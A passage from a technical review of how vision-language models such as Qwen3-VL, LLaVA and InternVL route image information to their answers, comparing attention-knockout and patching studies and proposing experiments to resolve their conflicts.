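The route for localization depended on the picture. The answer followed the image tokens for a single shape on a white background and the question tokens for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a photograph contains other objects, so the model first has to find the right one. The photograph pairs also tested only left and right, whereas the shapes could be in any of four places.

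These patterns mostly held in larger models of the same family, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The biggest exception was synthetic relations in the 8B model, where 79.5% of answers followed the question tokens, compared with 98% in the 4B model and 100% in the 32B model. Rewording the questions didn't change which source the answers mostly followed.

### Normal use and necessity come apart

Cutting image→last raised accuracy on photographs by 1.4 points, or two answers, whereas it should lower accuracy if recognition normally uses the direct route. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model takes the information from the question tokens when it can't get it directly from the image tokens.

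The noise test makes this plausible, because the question tokens contained enough information to name 81.9% of the objects. They must also contain it in a normal run, because cutting image→last changes only the last position, which the earlier question tokens can't attend to. Rerouting therefore means that the last position starts to use information the question tokens already contained.

The model may even use this copy in normal runs. Interchange patching gives the two sources conflicting information, and the answer shows which source has more influence when they conflict. In normal runs, the sources usually carry the same information, and the last position could be using both. It is therefore safer to conclude that the direct route dominates than that the model uses only the direct route.

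For relations, in contrast, the model uses the route through the question tokens more often than it needs to. On synthetic pictures, 98% of answers followed the question tokens, but cutting image→question lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points. Accuracy without an image was 25%, so the cut removed 14% of what the image contributed. The model can usually answer even when the question tokens have no access to the image. Another route therefore seems to be a fallback here, although Salazar and colleagues describe the text-mediated route as the fallback.

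Averages can also hide cases where the direct route matters. Cutting image→last lowered accuracy on natural relations by an average of 1.5 points across five datasets. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points on the dataset of arranged two-object scenes, and stayed the same or rose slightly on the other four.

### Listing the answers changes the route

Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted recognition towards the question tokens. When the researchers replaced these tokens' states in the middle layers, the model's most probable answer changed to the other picture's shape for a substantial share of the synthetic pictures. Replacing the states never had this effect when the question was open. Accuracy was 100% with either prompt, so the difference doesn't come from one format being too hard.

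A likely reason is that the word "circle" is now in the question and can receive information from the picture, as with the pairs of descriptions that Testa and colleagues used. The format made little difference to relations and localization, and the dominant route stayed the same for both.

This helps reconcile the two earlier knockout studies. Neo and colleagues asked open recognition questions, while most of Zhang and colleagues' questions named the relevant objects or listed the options. Object names and listed options both give image information a suitable place in the question. The studies also blocked different edges, so the difference in questions may not explain the whole disagreement.

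### Three harmless cuts in Qwen

On the synthetic recognition task, Qwen3-VL-4B names the right shape 24.5% of the time without an image, about what it would get by guessing among four shapes. It therefore needs the image, yet each of the three cuts left accuracy at 100%.

Two routes that can replace each other would explain this. Wang and colleagues describe the general case as two identical circuits joined by OR, where either is enough for the right answer. Removing just one leaves the answer correct, so a researcher who removes them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The researcher has to remove both to see that the model needs at least one of them.

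Another explanation is that the shape could still have reached the last position through a role marker, one of the template tokens, because none of the three cuts blocks that path. This would also explain why the answers followed the image when the researchers replaced the question states, since the role marker could still receive information from the original image. Kim, Kang and colleagues found that role markers carry image information when models, including some from the earlier Qwen2-VL family, name an object.

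The words that begin the model's reply are less likely to hold the image information. In a further test, Salazar and colleagues started the reply with "It is a" and replaced the states of those words along with the question's. For synthetic pictures, all the answers still followed the image.

Blocking image→last and image→question together would distinguish between the explanations. More generally, three groups of later tokens attend to the image tokens, and letting only one group do so at a time shows which can supply the answer.

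| Edges cut | Edge left open | What accuracy near 100% would show |
|---|---|---|
| image→question and image→template | image→last | the last position can get the shape by reading the image itself |
| image→last and image→template | image→question | the question tokens can supply the shape |
| image→last and image→question | image→template | the template tokens can supply the shape |
| all three | none | the mask has an error |

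If accuracy fell to about 24.5% in the third row, the route through the template tokens would not be enough on its own. Since blocking either image→last or image→question alone is harmless, this would mean that each can compensate when the other is blocked. If accuracy stayed near 100%, we could learn little about those two edges from the single cuts, because the route through the template tokens would have been open in both.

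The end-of-image marker needs a separate knockout because it can pass image information to the question, which would leave an indirect route through the text open in the third row.

Blocking more attention edges also disturbs the model more, so a fall to 24.5% might not come from missing information alone. To check this, a researcher could leave those edges open but give the same token positions the image tokens' keys and values from another picture. If the model then outputs the other picture's shape, the edges carry the shape. If it outputs neither shape, the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

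Recording probabilities would also help, because a cut could make the correct shape much less probable and still leave accuracy at 100% if the other three shapes ranked lower.

### One cut that removes everything in LLaVA

The same task gives a very different result in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows the change in accuracy on synthetic recognition for all three models.

| Model | With image | Without image | image→last cut | image→question cut | question→last cut |
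|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 24.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 100% | 26.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100% | 24.5% | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |

The knockout result in LLaVA seems to conflict with the interchange patching results. Cutting image→question removed the image's whole contribution to accuracy, which strongly suggests that LLaVA uses the text-mediated route. But Salazar and colleagues report that interchange patching shows the same overall pattern in LLaVA as in Qwen, except in synthetic localization, where LLaVA uses the text-mediated route. If recognition doesn't go through the question tokens, it is unclear why cutting them off from the image destroys it.

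The patching may have missed a transfer that takes place over many layers. For LLaVA, the study reports only swaps at one layer at a time. After such a swap, the question tokens can attend to the original picture again in later layers and recover its shape. Replacing their states at every layer would prevent this, but the study reports that test, and one using windows of three layers, only for Qwen models.

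Another possibility is that the question tokens carry information that is the same for both pictures. In each synthetic pair, the object's shape changes but its colour and location stay the same. Suppose the question tokens receive the object's location, and the last position uses it to find the right image tokens and read the shape from them. Swapping the question states would then have no effect, because both runs contain the same location. Cutting image→question would remove the location from the question tokens, so the last position could no longer find the shape. Cui and colleagues found a similar sequence in Qwen2-VL, where the last position first received the location of a coloured square and then its colour.

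One can test this with pairs of pictures in which the object differs in both shape and position. If the question tokens carry only the object's position, replacing their states with those from the other picture should make the last token attend to an empty part of the original picture, and accuracy should fall.

The cut may also do damage that has little to do with losing the image's content. Without the image tokens, the question tokens can read only one another and the opening text, at every layer. Their states may become so unusual that they disrupt every position that reads them. This seems to happen in the robot model π<sub>0.5</sub>, where a second cut restored much of the performance that a first cut had destroyed. To test this in LLaVA, a researcher could cut image→question, then stop the template tokens and the last position from reading the question. If accuracy rose after the second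 cut, damaged question states would be the likely cause of the original drop.

An accuracy of 24.5% is 98 correct answers out of 400, which a model could reach by naming the same shape every time. Checking LLaVA's answers would show whether it did this after the cut. If it did, no usable shape information reached the answer, but we still wouldn't know whether the information was missing or the model couldn't use it.

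The best first test would be to replace the question states at all layers in LLaVA, since this needs no new pictures and would make the comparison with Qwen fair. If the answers then followed the question tokens, patching and knockout would no longer conflict. If they still followed the image, shared information and damaged states would become the leading explanations.

### Does processing compensate for the cut?

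In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) tried to measure what happens inside a model after a knockout. They blocked the image→question route at all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B, using the same six types of GQA question as Zhang and colleagues. They then estimated how well the image tokens and question tokens could predict the correct answer's score.

Their method, partial information decomposition, divides this predictive information into four parts:

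$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

Here *X*<sub>V</sub> is the average state of the image tokens, *X*<sub>L</sub> is the average state of the question tokens and *Y* is the score of the correct answer. *R* is redundant information, which is available from either group alone. *U*<sub>V</sub> is available only from the image tokens and *U*<sub>L</sub> only from the question tokens. *S*, the synergy, is available only from both together. For example, you need to see both of two tossed coins to learn anything about whether they match.

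In the unmodified model, about 81% of the predictive information in the final layer came only from the question tokens. Wu and colleagues interpret this as visual information that has moved into the text. They predicted that the knockout would trap that information in the image tokens and so increase *U*<sub>V</sub>. They also expected synergy and total information to rise as the model compensated with less efficient processing.

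| Question type | Change in *U*<sub>V</sub> | Change in *S* | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseRel | +18.1% | +25.9% | +8.6% |
| LogicalObj | +7.7% | +9.8% | +4.1% |
| QueryAttr | 0% | +25.2% | +10.0% |
| CompareAttr | −86.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% |
| ChooseAttr | +6.0% | −5.0% | −2.1% |
| ChooseCat | +4.5% | −3.9% | −0.9% |

All three predictions held for only two of the six types, ChooseRel and LogicalObj. Wu and colleagues attribute the other results to differences between the tasks, suggesting, for example, that ChooseAttr and ChooseCat hardly change because the image and the question contain much of the same information. The large percentage for CompareAttr is misleading because the value only fell from 0.08 to 0.01 bits.

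The idea of trapped information also conflicts with the order of LLaVA's usual prompt. The image tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, so blocking image→question can't change their states at any layer. If the image tokens are more predictive after blocking, either the score they predict has changed or the estimate contains an error.

A higher total isn't clear evidence of compensation either, because the knockout can make the answer's score depend more on the wording of the question. The question tokens would then predict that score better even if the model answered worse. The study doesn't report accuracy after the knockout, which would show whether the supposed compensation helped. The estimates also depend on averaging all the tokens in each group, compressing the averages and fitting approximately normal distributions, so Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute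 values.

The method used by McGrath and colleagues would test this more directly. A researcher could measure how much each later layer adds to the correct answer's score at the last position, with and without the cut. If the model compensates, some layers should add more after the cut. To find where the increase comes from, the researcher could split the attention heads' contribution into the parts that come from the question, template and image tokens. An increase from the question tokens after cutting image→last would be good evidence of rerouting.

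### Combining the tests

No single test identifies the route, but the following procedure covers most of the gaps.

1. Measure accuracy with and without the image, for open questions and for questions that list the options. Treat these as separate tasks, because the route may differ.
2. Build pairs of pictures that share a question but have different answers. Vary colour and position in some pairs as well as the answer. Include pairs with the same answer, where a swap shouldn't change it.
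3. Replace the states of the image tokens, question tokens, template tokens and last position separately, one layer at a time. Then replace the question and template tokens' states at all layers. Record the restoration score and whether each answer matches the original picture, the other picture or neither.
4. Cut image→question, image→template and image→last in every combination. With no cut and the cut of all three, this gives eight runs per question.
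5. Insert the question tokens' states from the real picture into a run on a noise image, and repeat this with a plain image. Do the same for the template tokens.
6. If patching and knockout disagree, check whether later layers contribute more after the cut, and whether a further cut improves accuracy.

The researcher can then interpret the results of steps 3 to 5 together. The table applies to the question tokens when their states have been replaced at all layers.

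| Do answers follow the replaced question states? | Effect of cutting image→question | Accuracy with a noise image | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | large loss | high | the model normally uses this route and has no full replacement |
| Yes | little loss | high | the model normally uses this route but can switch to another |
| No | little loss | high | the question holds a spare copy, and another route dominates |
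| No | little loss | low | the question tokens contribute little |
| No | large loss | high or low | the pictures share what the question carries, or the cut damages other processing |

On this reading, Qwen3-VL-4B's results for relations in photographs belong in the first row, those for synthetic relations in the second and those for recognition in the third. LLaVA's results for synthetic recognition may belong in the last row, but we can't tell until someone replaces the model's question states at all layers.

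## Tracing long answers, reasoning and follow-up questions

When a model answers in one word, the image only has to influence one prediction, made at the last position of the prompt. In a longer answer, the model predicts each later token from a new position, which can attend to the image tokens, the question tokens and everything the model has written so far. Researchers therefore have to choose the generation step at which a knockout starts, as well as the layers it covers.

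### More routes with every token

Suppose a model describing a street has written "A red bus is waiting next to a". It can get information about the next object directly from the image tokens or from the question tokens, which received image information during prefill. It can also use the positions of the words it has just written, since these could attend to the image too. The words themselves also carry image information, and cutting attention to the image can't remove "red" once it is in the text.

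Osaka and colleagues define each cut by a layer cutoff and a token cutoff, and block an edge if it falls past either one. With a layer cutoff of 40 and a token cutoff of 32, the answer has no access to the image in layers 40 and above from the first token, and none in any layer from token 33 onward. Because a layer cutoff always affects the start of the answer, researchers have to drop it to study late steps alone.

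The researcher also has to decide how the answer continues after the cut. If the model writes freely, a small loss of information may change one word, which can then make the rest of the answer very different. Alternatively, the researcher can feed the model its original answer and measure the probability of each word. This prevents errors from building up, but the earlier words still supply image information that the model might not have written after the cut.

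### Describing a photograph

Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2-76B write open-ended image descriptions with and without knockout, and compared the two by F1. Even nearly harmless knockouts score about 0.8 on this measure. When they blocked image→generated at all layers, F1 averaged 0.4 over 80 COCO photographs. For a picture of a black cat in a bathroom sink, the model still described the cat and the sink but left out the tap, the toothpaste and the mouthwash. The model could only get image information from what the prompt's text positions had stored during prefill, so these positions hold a rough summary of the picture.

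When Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked the flow of information from the image tokens to the question tokens, F1 fell to 0, even though the generated tokens could still attend to the image at every layer. They conclude that the model depends on the summary in the question tokens.

A score of 0 probably overstates this dependence. In the published examples, the model replied that it couldn't describe images, rather than describing them badly, and in one case it repeatedly wrote "I'm sorry". The researchers divide the sequence into image, question and generated tokens, so the last position of the prompt counts as part of the question. The cut therefore makes the model generate the first word of its reply without access to the image. Once it has begun an apology, it may continue it regardless of what later tokens can attend to. A researcher could test this by starting the reply with "The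 image shows" and letting the model continue.

The question group also evidently includes formatting text, since Kaduri and colleagues count 60 tokens in it and the instruction "describe the image" has only a few. Role markers carried image information in the models that Kim, Kang and colleagues tested, so the formatting tokens may hold part of the summary here too.

The finer details seem to come directly from the image tokens. Kaduri and colleagues collected 231 objects that the model normally named but left out when generated tokens were blocked from attending to image tokens. In the middle layers, attention from the words for these objects peaked on or right next to the object in almost 73% of cases. Attention weights alone are weak evidence, but the knockout results support the same conclusion. Letting generated tokens attend to the image only in layers 20–40 restored most of the missing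 details.

All these scores depend on GPT-4, the language model that compared the descriptions. To check its accuracy, the researchers asked people whether a given object appeared in a given description, using 316 objects from 20 photographs. GPT-4's answers matched theirs 95.7% of the time. However, the people agreed with one another only 92.2% of the time, and the 95.7% figure leaves out over 100 answers that went against the majority. One worked example in GPT-4's instructions also mistakenly lists the same horses as both missing and present, although the totals are right. These problems make small differences in F1 hard to interpret, but they could not turn a score of 0.8 into 0.4.

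### Measuring a whole answer by its probability

F1 ignores everything except objects, so it can't be used for a chain of reasoning. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, extended the probability measure of Zhang and colleagues to long answers. They feed the model its own answer of *L* tokens, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, and take the *L*-th root before comparing the two runs:

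$$\Delta = 100 \cdot \frac{\hat p^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the whole answer without the cut and *p̂* is its probability with the cut. The root corrects for the answer's length. If a cut lowers the probability of every token by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.84%, which makes a small effect look almost total. With the root, the change is −5%, the same as for each token.

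The correction can also hide an important loss. Suppose only 5 of the 125 tokens depend on the image, and the cut lowers the probability of each of them by 90%. The measure then gives −8.8%, even though the answer has lost nearly all its visual content, so individual tokens are worth checking as well as the average.

Saporita and colleagues applied attention knockout in nine-layer windows to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaMA 3.2-11B-Vision. The LLaMA model brings in the image through separate cross-attention layers. The tasks were reading text in photographs (TextVQA), writing captions (COCO) and answering questions about charts step by step (ChartQA). They kept up to about 2,000 correct answers for each model and task.

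In all three models, captions depended on image→last after the main transfer from image to text. This dependence faded in LLaVA's highest layers but persisted in the other two models. For Zhang and colleagues' short questions, by contrast, blocking image→last in LLaVA made almost no difference. A caption keeps introducing new objects, and the details needed for each word can't be determined exactly during prefill.

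The layers where blocking information flow from image to text did the most damage differed between models. LLaVA had two dips that began in the lowest layers, LLaMA had one that began at its first cross-attention layers, and Qwen had one in the middle layers. Wrong answers on TextVQA showed the same patterns, so a normal-looking trace doesn't mean the model read the picture correctly.

### The lowest layers again

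LLaVA's early dip seems to conflict with the results for InternVL2-76B, which described photographs well even when it could access the image only in layers 20–40. Answer length can't explain the difference, because Saporita and colleagues found the early dip in captions too.

Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention from a given layer onward and found that descriptions were poor when only the lowest layers were open, so access in those layers is not sufficient. A sliding window over the lowest layers instead leaves all the others open, so a dip in the answer's probability shows that early access helps, even if it is not sufficient.

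The run with only layers 20–40 open is a closer comparison, because it blocks the lowest layers too. But a word can become much less probable without changing F1, as long as it is still the model's most probable word. The early dip may also come largely from disturbed attention rather than lost image information, as *VisiPruner*'s experiments suggest.

The layers that carry the information also differ between models. In InternVL2-76B, layers 20–40 are the second quarter of the network. When Kaduri and colleagues repeated their tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that layers 4–20 carried most of the information. That range covers about half the network and starts much lower.

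### Which words need the image

Saporita and colleagues also applied their measure to single words. For some of the most frequent words, the table shows the largest drop in probability when they blocked image→text.

| Model and task | Large drop | Small drop |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | "another" 70%, "near" 55% | "a" 10%, "food" 1% |
| LLaMA 3.2-Vision, captions | "showcasing" 79%, "situated" 64% | "depicts" 5%, "image" 0.3% |
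| LLaMA 3.2-Vision, charts | "examine" 77%, "subtract" 58% | "of" 3%, "need" 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, charts | "examine" 62%, "find" 37% | "of" 4%, "the" 3% |

Articles and prepositions hardly need the image. More surprisingly, neither does "food", although it names something in the picture. Saporita and colleagues explain that LLaVA usually writes it in phrases such as "a plate of food", where "plate of" has already made the word likely, so most of the visual information came in earlier.

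They conclude that words for relations and steps in a procedure are strongly grounded in the image. That is doubtful for a word like "examine", which fits almost any chart. The model could just as well have written "look at" or "read", so a cut that shifts its wording lowers the probability of "examine" even if it removes no information about the chart. A better test would compare words that must differ between two pictures, such as "red" and "blue" in otherwise identical captions.

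For the charts, the researchers also put the finished reasoning into the input and traced only the final answer. Blocking image→text then had almost no effect on LLaMA and Qwen, and a small effect on LLaVA. The models evidently take the answer from the reasoning. In some cases they just copy it, as in one published example that gives a bar's value as 72 and then ends with "FINAL ANSWER: 72".

### Cutting off the image for a single word

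In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) blocked the image only at chosen words and let the model continue. Each input contained a photograph of fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle. The model had to reply in the form "The fruit in the image is … The answer to the math puzzle is …", so the researchers knew which word should depend on the image.

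The experiment used two kinds of block. A "lazy" block stops only the current position from attending to the image, so other text positions can still pass image information to it. A "total" block stops every position after the image from attending to the image, which also prevents this indirect transfer at that step. The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly.

| Model | No block | Lazy block at the fruit's name | Total block at the fruit's name | Total block at "The fruit in the image is" |
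|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 69.5 |

The models need the image when they name the fruit, but not when they write the introductory words. In both 7B models, the total block lowered accuracy by about 18 points more than the lazy block, so a good deal of image information reached the name through other text positions.

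The smallest model did better under the total block, although that block removes more information. Gupta and colleagues trace this to the kind of errors it made, since the lazy block caused more replies that are always wrong. They describe four ways in which models respond to a blocked image:

- They guess from the language prior, meaning the words that are likely without any picture. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" for 579 of the 927 photographs, including 104 of the 179 strawberries.
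- They borrow a word from elsewhere in the prompt. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B wrote that the fruit was "cats" after a puzzle about pets, and did something similar in 50–60% of its replies.
- They deny that there is a picture or a fruit. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for about 44% of the photographs. The denial sometimes continued after the block had ended.
- They recover. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote that the fruit was "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges", which counts as correct.

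Qwen2.5-VL-3B could still name 70 of 110 grapes and 100 of 179 strawberries after a total block. Guessing couldn't produce so many different right answers. The model recovered because the block lasted for only one step, and it could use the image again at the next one.

Accuracy after a cut therefore depends on both how much information is missing and how the model responds to the loss. Two models that have lost the same information will get different scores if one produces a guess and the other produces a denial that it sees anything. InternVL2-76B's apologies seem to be the same kind of denial, which would explain its F1 of 0. It helps to sort the wrong answers into types before comparing models.

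Blocking attention to sources other than the image can also make a long answer fail. When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the instruction at the point where the model should turn to the puzzle, LLaVA-OneVision-7B attempted an answer to the puzzle in 0.2% of cases instead of 84%. When they blocked attention to the model's own earlier output throughout, it got stuck in loops such as "The fruit in the fruit in the".

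Timing also matters when strengthening attention to improve answers. In a task where a caption contradicts a photograph about how two objects are placed, LLaVA-OneVision-7B described both versions correctly in 21.3% of cases. Strengthening its attention to each source only when it began to describe that source's version raised this to 49.8%. Strengthening attention to the image throughout lowered it to 8.6%.

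### Answering directly or step by step

Osaka and colleagues studied how long a model needs the image while it reasons. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, to count objects of one colour in synthetic scenes and objects in photographs from the TallyQA dataset. The model either gave only the final answer or first reasoned step by step in at most 120 words.

Direct answers needed the image only while the model processed the question. Blocking the question tokens from the image did no damage if the block began at layer 44 or later for the synthetic scenes, or at about layer 24 or later for the photographs. Blocking the role markers or the answer tokens from the image had no visible effect at any layer. The researchers blocked each group separately, so when one route was blocked, image information may have taken another.

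Step-by-step answers were less accurate when the answer tokens couldn't attend to the image, even though the question tokens had full access to it. On the synthetic scenes, blocking access after 32 answer tokens reduced accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it after the first, and blocking it after 64 had little effect. On TallyQA, blocking it after 32 tokens already had little effect.

The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but started the reply with "Answer:", which made the model answer at once. The instruction itself therefore isn't the cause. The content and length of the reasoning could both matter, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

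On TallyQA, the model was no more accurate when it reasoned than when it answered directly, and blocking its attention to the image during the reasoning made it less accurate. The question tokens held enough information for the model to answer directly, but it evidently didn't fully use that information when it wrote out its reasoning.

### Supplying the missing facts as text

If the model attends to the image for particular facts, cutting that attention should do no harm when the prompt states those facts. Osaka and colleagues tested this by adding different texts to the counting questions. Listing every object and its colour eliminated the performance loss, even though the list didn't give the count. The same list without colours didn't eliminate it, and neither did unrelated text of the same length as the full list.

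They also tested follow-up questions. In one example, the first question asks which quarter of the picture contains the only red triangle, and the fixed reply is "lower_right". The next question asks how many blue objects are in that quarter. The first reply is correct but contains nothing about blue objects, and the step-by-step answer to the second question was still less accurate after the cut.

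The loss almost vanished when the first reply also listed "a blue square, a red triangle, and a red square". A reply of equal length that named the shapes without their colours didn't have this effect. The loss depends on whether the text contains the facts needed for the current question, not on whether the earlier answer was correct or how long it was.

On GQA photographs, where the model had to name the colour of an object, cutting the answer's access to the image had little effect on accuracy as long as the question tokens could still attend to it. When they couldn't, the cut reduced accuracy. One colour may be easy to store in the question tokens, while counting requires the colours of several objects.

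### The same words with a different history

Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image made the answer depend more on direct access to it. But the blocking also changed what the model wrote, so the first 64 tokens might already have contained more useful facts in one condition than in the other.

Osaka and colleagues controlled for this by replaying the same 64 tokens with the question's access open or blocked, recomputing all hidden states from the question onward. They then cut the answer's access from token 65 onward and let the model continue. All results below are for 100 follow-up counting questions with the short first reply.

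| How the model first wrote the 64 tokens | Question's access in the replay | Accuracy without the cut | Accuracy with the cut | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| question could attend to the image | open | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| question could attend to the image | blocked | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| question could not attend to the image | open | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| question could not attend to the image | blocked | 69% | 33% | 36 points |

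With identical words, the loss was larger when the question had no access, by 8 points in the first pair (95% interval 1 to 15) and by 20 points in the second (9 to 31). How much the model still needs the image therefore depends on the hidden states behind the words as well as on the words themselves.

The accuracies without the cut differ, which complicates the comparison, but correcting for this strengthens the result. The three possible counts were about equally common, so always giving the same count would score about 33%. The cut removed 11% and 30% of the model's advantage over that score in the first pair, and 32% and 100% in the second.

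In 43 of the 67 wrong answers behind the last row, the model made the same mistake after the cut, stating that the quarter contained only the object from the first question. It treated objects it couldn't see as absent rather than forgetting their colours one by one. This resembles the denials that Gupta and colleagues observed. The replay changed the states of both the question and the 64 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which states make the difference.

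### Before and after the model writes what it needs

A fixed cutoff such as token 64 comes early in one chain of reasoning and late in another, so Osaka and colleagues chose the cutoff for each reply based on its content. In the "before" condition, they cut access just as the model was about to name the first colour it needed. In the "after" condition, they waited until it had written both colours, or a complete list that implied the right count.

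| Question's access | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| open | 16.7 points | 0.0 points |
| blocked | 29.0 points | 1.4 points |

Some replies never reached the second stage, but the pattern was the same when the researchers compared only images whose replies reached both stages. Their rule for labelling the text uses the objects' true colours, so a deployed system couldn't apply it. No independent person checked the labels.

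The loss in the "before" condition could still come from disruption rather than missing facts. To test this, the researchers left the image edges open but replaced the cached keys and values of the image tokens with those from a recoloured scene that had a different count. The text positions kept their own states. If disruption alone explained the loss, the wrong answers should not tend towards the new scene's count.

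The swap moved answers towards the new count before the model had written the colours, but not afterwards. Recolouring an object outside the relevant quarter lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero. The model was therefore using the colours in the image tokens before it had written them down.

Osaka and colleagues don't claim that writing down the colours causes the change. The model may read the colours back from its own text, but it may also have already computed the count in its hidden states, so that the text only reflects it. Changing a colour word in the model's text but not the image would help distinguish these explanations. If the count changed to match the altered word, the model would be using what it had written.

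### A second model family

Some of these results also held for InternVL3-14B on the synthetic scenes. Direct answers again depended on the question tokens being able to attend to the image, and step-by-step answers lost accuracy when the answer tokens could not. On follow-up questions, a first reply that listed the colours prevented most of the accuracy loss.

Two results carried over only partly to InternVL3. In InternVL3, the different descriptions had similar effects on follow-up questions, whereas in Qwen only the complete description removed the loss. Blocking the question's access also made InternVL3 more sensitive to a cut at the start of the answer but hardly at later steps, whereas in Qwen the difference persisted at later steps. Results for the fixed 64-token replay, the content-based cutoffs and the swap of cached image states are available only for Qwen, so it is unknown whether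 they would hold in InternVL3.

### Facts stated and unstated in a conversation

In a real conversation, a system may need an image's cached states to answer many unpredictable questions. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture with a red mug and a clock. The user first asks what is on the table and later asks for the time. If the system has deleted the clock's image tokens by then and never mentioned the time in its earlier replies, it no longer has that information.

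They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,064 ten-turn conversations about photographs from the VisDial dataset. After the model had processed the image once, they blocked it from reading any of the image's cached states and measured how much worse it predicted the reference answers from the second turn onward. The average loss per token rose by 0.322, which corresponds to a fall of about 28% in the length-corrected probability that Saporita and colleagues use. But in a quarter of the conversations the model predicted the answers slightly better without the image, so the average understates the effect in the conversations where the image matters most.

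A small loss can mean that the question didn't need the image, or that the earlier replies already contained the answer. To distinguish these, Chen and colleagues removed the image states, the states of the assistant's earlier replies, or both. With *L* as the loss on the next answer, they calculate

$$I = L_{\text{neither}} - L_{\text{no image}} - L_{\text{no replies}} + L_{\text{both}}$$

where the subscripts say what remains readable: neither source, only the replies, only the image, or both. Suppose the loss is 0.5 with both sources, 0.6 with either one missing and 2.0 with neither. Then *I* = 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.3. A clearly positive value means that each source can replace the other, a case that removing them one at a time would miss.

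This score doesn't measure which information the replies contain, so the researchers also varied whether the assistant had already stated the fact that the next question asked for. The cached text could replace the image when the assistant had stated the fact, but not reliably when it hadn't. In the latter case, any traces of the fact in the text's hidden states depended on the model. This fits Osaka and colleagues' findings on follow-up questions, where a correct reply helped only if it contained the colours needed for the next question.

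### Keeping part of the image for later

Kaduri and colleagues were more optimistic about deleting image tokens. They had InternVL2-76B describe a picture, then kept only the states of the prompt's text tokens and of the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention in each layer. With this "compressed context", the model answered yes/no questions from the MME benchmark without processing the picture again.

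| What the model could use | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The full image | 84.8% | 1,695 |
| Prompt text and top 5% of image tokens | 81.5% | 201 |
| Prompt text and top 2% of image tokens | 77.2% | 151 |
| Top 2% of image tokens only | 62.4% | 91 |
| Prompt text only | 61.0% | 60 |

The study's introduction describes the compressed context as 20 times smaller, with 96% of the full performance. The 96% matches the table, but the context is only about 8 times smaller, at 201 tokens instead of 1,695. The 96% also overstates how much performance was kept, because guessing on yes/no questions gives about 50%. The compressed context kept 90% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the prompt text alone kept 32%.

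The compressed context also kept facts that the description left out. GPT-4 answered 35.9% of the questions about celebrities correctly when given only the written description, compared with 79.4% for the compressed context. Unstated facts can survive, but mainly with the help of some image tokens.

Chen and colleagues found that attention was a poor way to choose those tokens. They divided each picture into 16 regions and ranked these by the attention they received during the first question. Across 200 conversations, this ranking had a slightly negative correlation (−0.10) with how much the later answers depended on each region, and keeping the top-ranked regions worked worse than keeping random ones. In 152 of the conversations, the region that received the most attention was the first one in the sequence. Ranking the regions by their measured effect on later answers instead clearly beat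 random selection.

The two studies ranked image tokens by different kinds of attention. A description mentions many objects, so its words attend to much of the picture, while a first question may concern only the mug. Kaduri and colleagues also didn't compare their selection with an equal number of random image tokens. Without that control, we can't tell whether their result depends on choosing the right tokens or almost any small sample of the image would be enough for yes/no questions.
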